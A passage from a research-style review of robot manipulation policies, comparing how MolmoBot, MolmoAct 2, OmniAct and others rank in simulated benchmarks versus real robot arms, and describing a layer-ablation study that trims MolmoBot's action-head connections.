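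### The opposite order in the simulator

Fang and colleagues also ran MolmoAct 2 on the simulated benchmark from the MolmoBot paper, which has seven tasks and 1,000 attempts at each. Their results table leaves out MolmoBot itself, so their description of MolmoAct 2 as the state of the art on this benchmark applies only to the policies they listed. Deshpande and colleagues had published MolmoBot's score. The two papers give identical figures for the baselines they share, so the scores should be comparable. All figures are in per cent:

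| Policy | Real kitchen | Simulation, all seven tasks | Simulation, pick-and-place into a container |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct 2 | 87.1 | 20.6 | 15.8 |
| MolmoBot | 48.4 | 64.1 | 66.4 |
| π0.5-DROID | 45.2 | 10.0 | 11.7 |

The real and simulated tasks differ somewhat, since three of the seven simulated tasks are variations on lifting an object without placing it anywhere. A fourth is also a lifting task, but with the outside camera in a random position, and MolmoBot led on it by 63.7% to 15.4%. MolmoBot also led by about 50 points on putting an object into a container, the simulated task closest to those in the kitchen. The two policies therefore rank in opposite orders in the simulator and the kitchen, by margins too large for chance.

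MolmoBot has an advantage in this benchmark because it trained with the same physics engine, the same simulated arm and objects from the same library, although the test houses and objects were new to it. Deshpande and colleagues measured how much such training can help by training π0.5 on MolmoBot-Data for 15,000 steps, which raised its average from 10.0% to 36.0%. That is well above MolmoAct 2's score, but it is not evidence that the retrained π0.5 would beat MolmoAct 2 in a real kitchen.

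A capable policy can score close to zero in an unfamiliar simulator. *MESA* (2026), which presents another simulated benchmark, reports that π0.5-DROID completed 1.77% of the intermediate steps in its tasks, and π0-DROID 0.60%. Making the simulated arm's controller behave more like the real one didn't help. *MESA* draws no conclusions about which policy was better, since the scores were so low.

A score in MolmoSpaces thus reflects both skill and familiarity with the simulator, and comparing MolmoBot with a policy trained on real data can't separate the two. In February, Kim and colleagues had reported a close match between simulated and real scores, but for other policies, since Ai2 had not yet released MolmoBot.

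### OmniAct and its many robot bodies

A policy trained in MolmoSpaces can also do well on real arms. In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one policy only on simulated demonstrations to control many different robots. Four of the ten researchers had also worked on MolmoBot.

A program generates each robot body at random, varying the number and type of joints, the lengths and weights of the parts, and the strength of the motors. About 84% of the candidates collide with themselves, and 97.5% of the rest can't reach ordinary grasping positions, so only about one in 250 is usable. The team produced a million usable bodies this way and had a planner attempt tasks with each. The dataset contains successful demonstrations from about 800,000 of them, totaling 2,740 hours, roughly half the length of MolmoBot-Data.

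The policy requires a description of the robot it controls. For every joint and fingertip, it receives the position, direction of movement and connections to other joints, all relative to each camera. It then predicts a movement for each joint. This lets a single network control arms with different numbers of joints, but it requires exact measurements of the camera positions, which MolmoBot doesn't need.

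OmniAct scored 69.1% with the Franka arm in MolmoSpaces, compared with 63.0% for MolmoBot, even though OmniAct had never trained on that arm. Much of the lead came from opening tasks, which MolmoBot's FR3 training had not included. OmniAct succeeded in 43.2% of attempts at these tasks and MolmoBot in 18.3%. On the four kinds of task that both policies had trained on, OmniAct averaged about 79% and MolmoBot about 77%.

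Fan and colleagues then tested pick-and-place on a real Franka arm with 20 arrangements of objects, some at the edge of the arm's reach. One of the other policies, DreamZero, predicts future camera images as well as actions.

| Policy | Robot data | Simulation, all tasks | Simulation, pick-and-place | Real Franka arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | Simulated | 69.1% | 79.3% | 14 of 20 |
| MolmoBot | Simulated | 63.0% | 78.9% | 8 of 20 |
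| π0.5-DROID | Real | 28.2% | 17.2% | 13 of 20 |
| MolmoAct 2 | Real | 22.5% | 18.6% | 14 of 20 |
| DreamZero | Real | 13.2% | 2.1% | 15 of 20 |

MolmoBot and MolmoAct 2 swap places again, this time within one paper. The real-world gap of 14 to 8 could be chance, since each policy had only 20 attempts, but it is in the same direction as the much clearer kitchen result. DreamZero did worst in simulation and best on the real arm, so the simulated scores don't reliably rank policies trained on real data either.

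Each policy made 80 attempts across the two later real-world tests, excluding the bowl task, which allowed partial credit. MolmoAct 2 succeeded in 70, and MolmoBot and π0.5-DROID in 40 each. Adding up different tests is crude, but MolmoBot did not repeat its twofold lead over π0.5-DROID from March.

OmniAct's 14 successes suggest that simulated data isn't in itself the cause of MolmoBot's weaker results. One possible cause is the choice of grasps. MolmoBot-Engine favors grasps from above, whereas Fan and colleagues allowed grasps from any direction the arm could manage. Gripping from the side helps with a flat knife or an object at the edge of the arm's reach. Fan's team didn't test this explanation on MolmoBot.

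On a second real arm, an OpenYAM with an unusual gripper, OmniAct succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts after training purely in simulation. MolmoAct 2 succeeded in seven, although it had trained on recordings of real YAM arms, and MolmoBot couldn't control this arm at all.

The number of robot bodies in the training data seems to matter. On simulated robots that the policy hadn't trained on, success fell from 63.0% to 56.5% with half of the bodies and to 36.2% with an eighth. But most bodies contributed only one or two demonstrations, so using fewer bodies also meant using fewer demonstrations, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

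### A test where simulation and reality agreed

Policies that have all trained in the same simulator can rank in the same order on a real robot as they do in that simulator. Hickok (2026) tested this in *SO-101 Bench* with the SO-101, a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. Hickok built a close simulated copy of a real table, arm and cameras, and recorded 3,629 demonstrations by steering the simulated arm. Hickok then trained four existing policies on these demonstrations, using the same amount of computing for each.

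A fifth system combined one of the four, Galaxea 0.5, with OpenAI's language model GPT-6.1 Sol. The language model wrote code to find and place objects and left the grasping to Galaxea 0.5. All five systems attempted the same 45 arrangements in simulation and on a real arm, in a room that didn't appear in the training data:

| System | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 | 29 of 45 |
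| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 | 11 of 45 |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 | 8 of 45 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 |

The five systems rank in the same order in both columns. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would match by chance once in 120 times. The simulated success rates were 9 to 31 percentage points higher than the real ones, partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and the robot easily knocked it out of place. Hickok also shrank many of the larger objects in the simulator, which may have made them easier to grip.

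Unlike MolmoBot, which was trained only in simulation, these policies started from models that had already learned from robot recordings. MolmoAct 2 had trained on 38,000 real demonstrations with this type of arm. The experiment shows that simulated demonstrations can be enough for the last stage of training, even on tasks as awkward as placing one object between two others. MolmoAct 2's last place is a poor guide to its ability, because it was still improving quickly when the computing budget ran out.

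Hickok lists several other recent projects that rely on simulated demonstrations. In OASIS, people steer robots inside a simulator filled with objects reconstructed from photographs. LEGS and Splat2Act adapt existing VLAs using only synthetic robot demonstrations, so they are closer to Hickok's experiment than to MolmoBot.

How closely the simulator copies the real set-up also affects how well simulated scores match real ones. In *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*, Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026) built two simulated copies of the same robot table and ran π0.5 and MolmoAct 2 in both. The first copy used each object's measured size and estimated weight and friction. The second used sizes judged by eye and the physics engine's default settings. The simulated scores were off by an average of 7.0 percentage points in the first copy and 17.5 in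 the second.

Scores in the careful copy had a correlation of 0.90 with real scores, compared with 0.51 for the other copy, although ten combinations of task and policy are too few to establish that difference. The researchers' employer, Kaedim, paid for the real trials, and the team's own software produced the careful copy, but an outside company ran and graded the trials. MolmoSpaces isn't meant to reproduce the particular kitchen where someone later tests a policy.

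### MolmoBot with fewer connections

Simulated tests are also more informative when they compare versions of one policy trained on the same data. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) used such tests to find out how much of MolmoBot's design is necessary. MolmoBot's action head takes input from all 36 layers of the language model.

The researchers ran the policy on a scene with two objects, such as an apple and a banana, and asked for the apple. They then repeated the run but replaced what one layer passed to the action head with what that layer had passed on when the instruction asked for the banana. If the arm now heads for the banana, that connection carries information about where to reach. Let $a$ be the original path to the apple, $b$ the path the arm takes when the instruction asks for the banana, and $p$ the path after the replacement. The effect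 is

$$E = \frac{(p-a)\cdot(b-a)}{|b-a|^2}$$

$E$ is 0 if the replacement doesn't move the path towards the other object, and 1 if it moves the path all the way there. Replacing layer 24 alone gave an $E$ of more than 0.5, and replacing three neighbouring layers around it gave almost 0.7. Most other single layers had little effect.

The team then removed most of the connections and trained the policy again. Each version made 3,000 attempts at three of MolmoBot's simulated tasks:

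| Layers connected to the action head | Training | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Released MolmoBot | 46.9% |
| 23 to 25 | Trained without the other connections | 46.7% |
| 24 | Trained without the other connections | 45.6% |
| 24 | Released MolmoBot plus 50,000 steps | 44.5% |
| 12 | Released MolmoBot plus 50,000 steps | 17.8% |

Removing 33 of the 36 connections barely lowered average performance. The score for picking up objects fell from 62.0% to 57.7%, while both placing tasks improved slightly. Which connections remain matters much more than how many, since the version that kept only layer 12 lost most of its ability.

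The smaller version also needs a third less computation, because the language model can stop after layer 25. On one H100 processor handling 64 requests at once, the time to produce a set of actions fell from 311 to 209 milliseconds. The team ran real-robot tests with π0.5, which succeeded in 67 of 100 attempts with three connected layers and 64 of 100 with all 18. They tested the reduced MolmoBot only in simulation.
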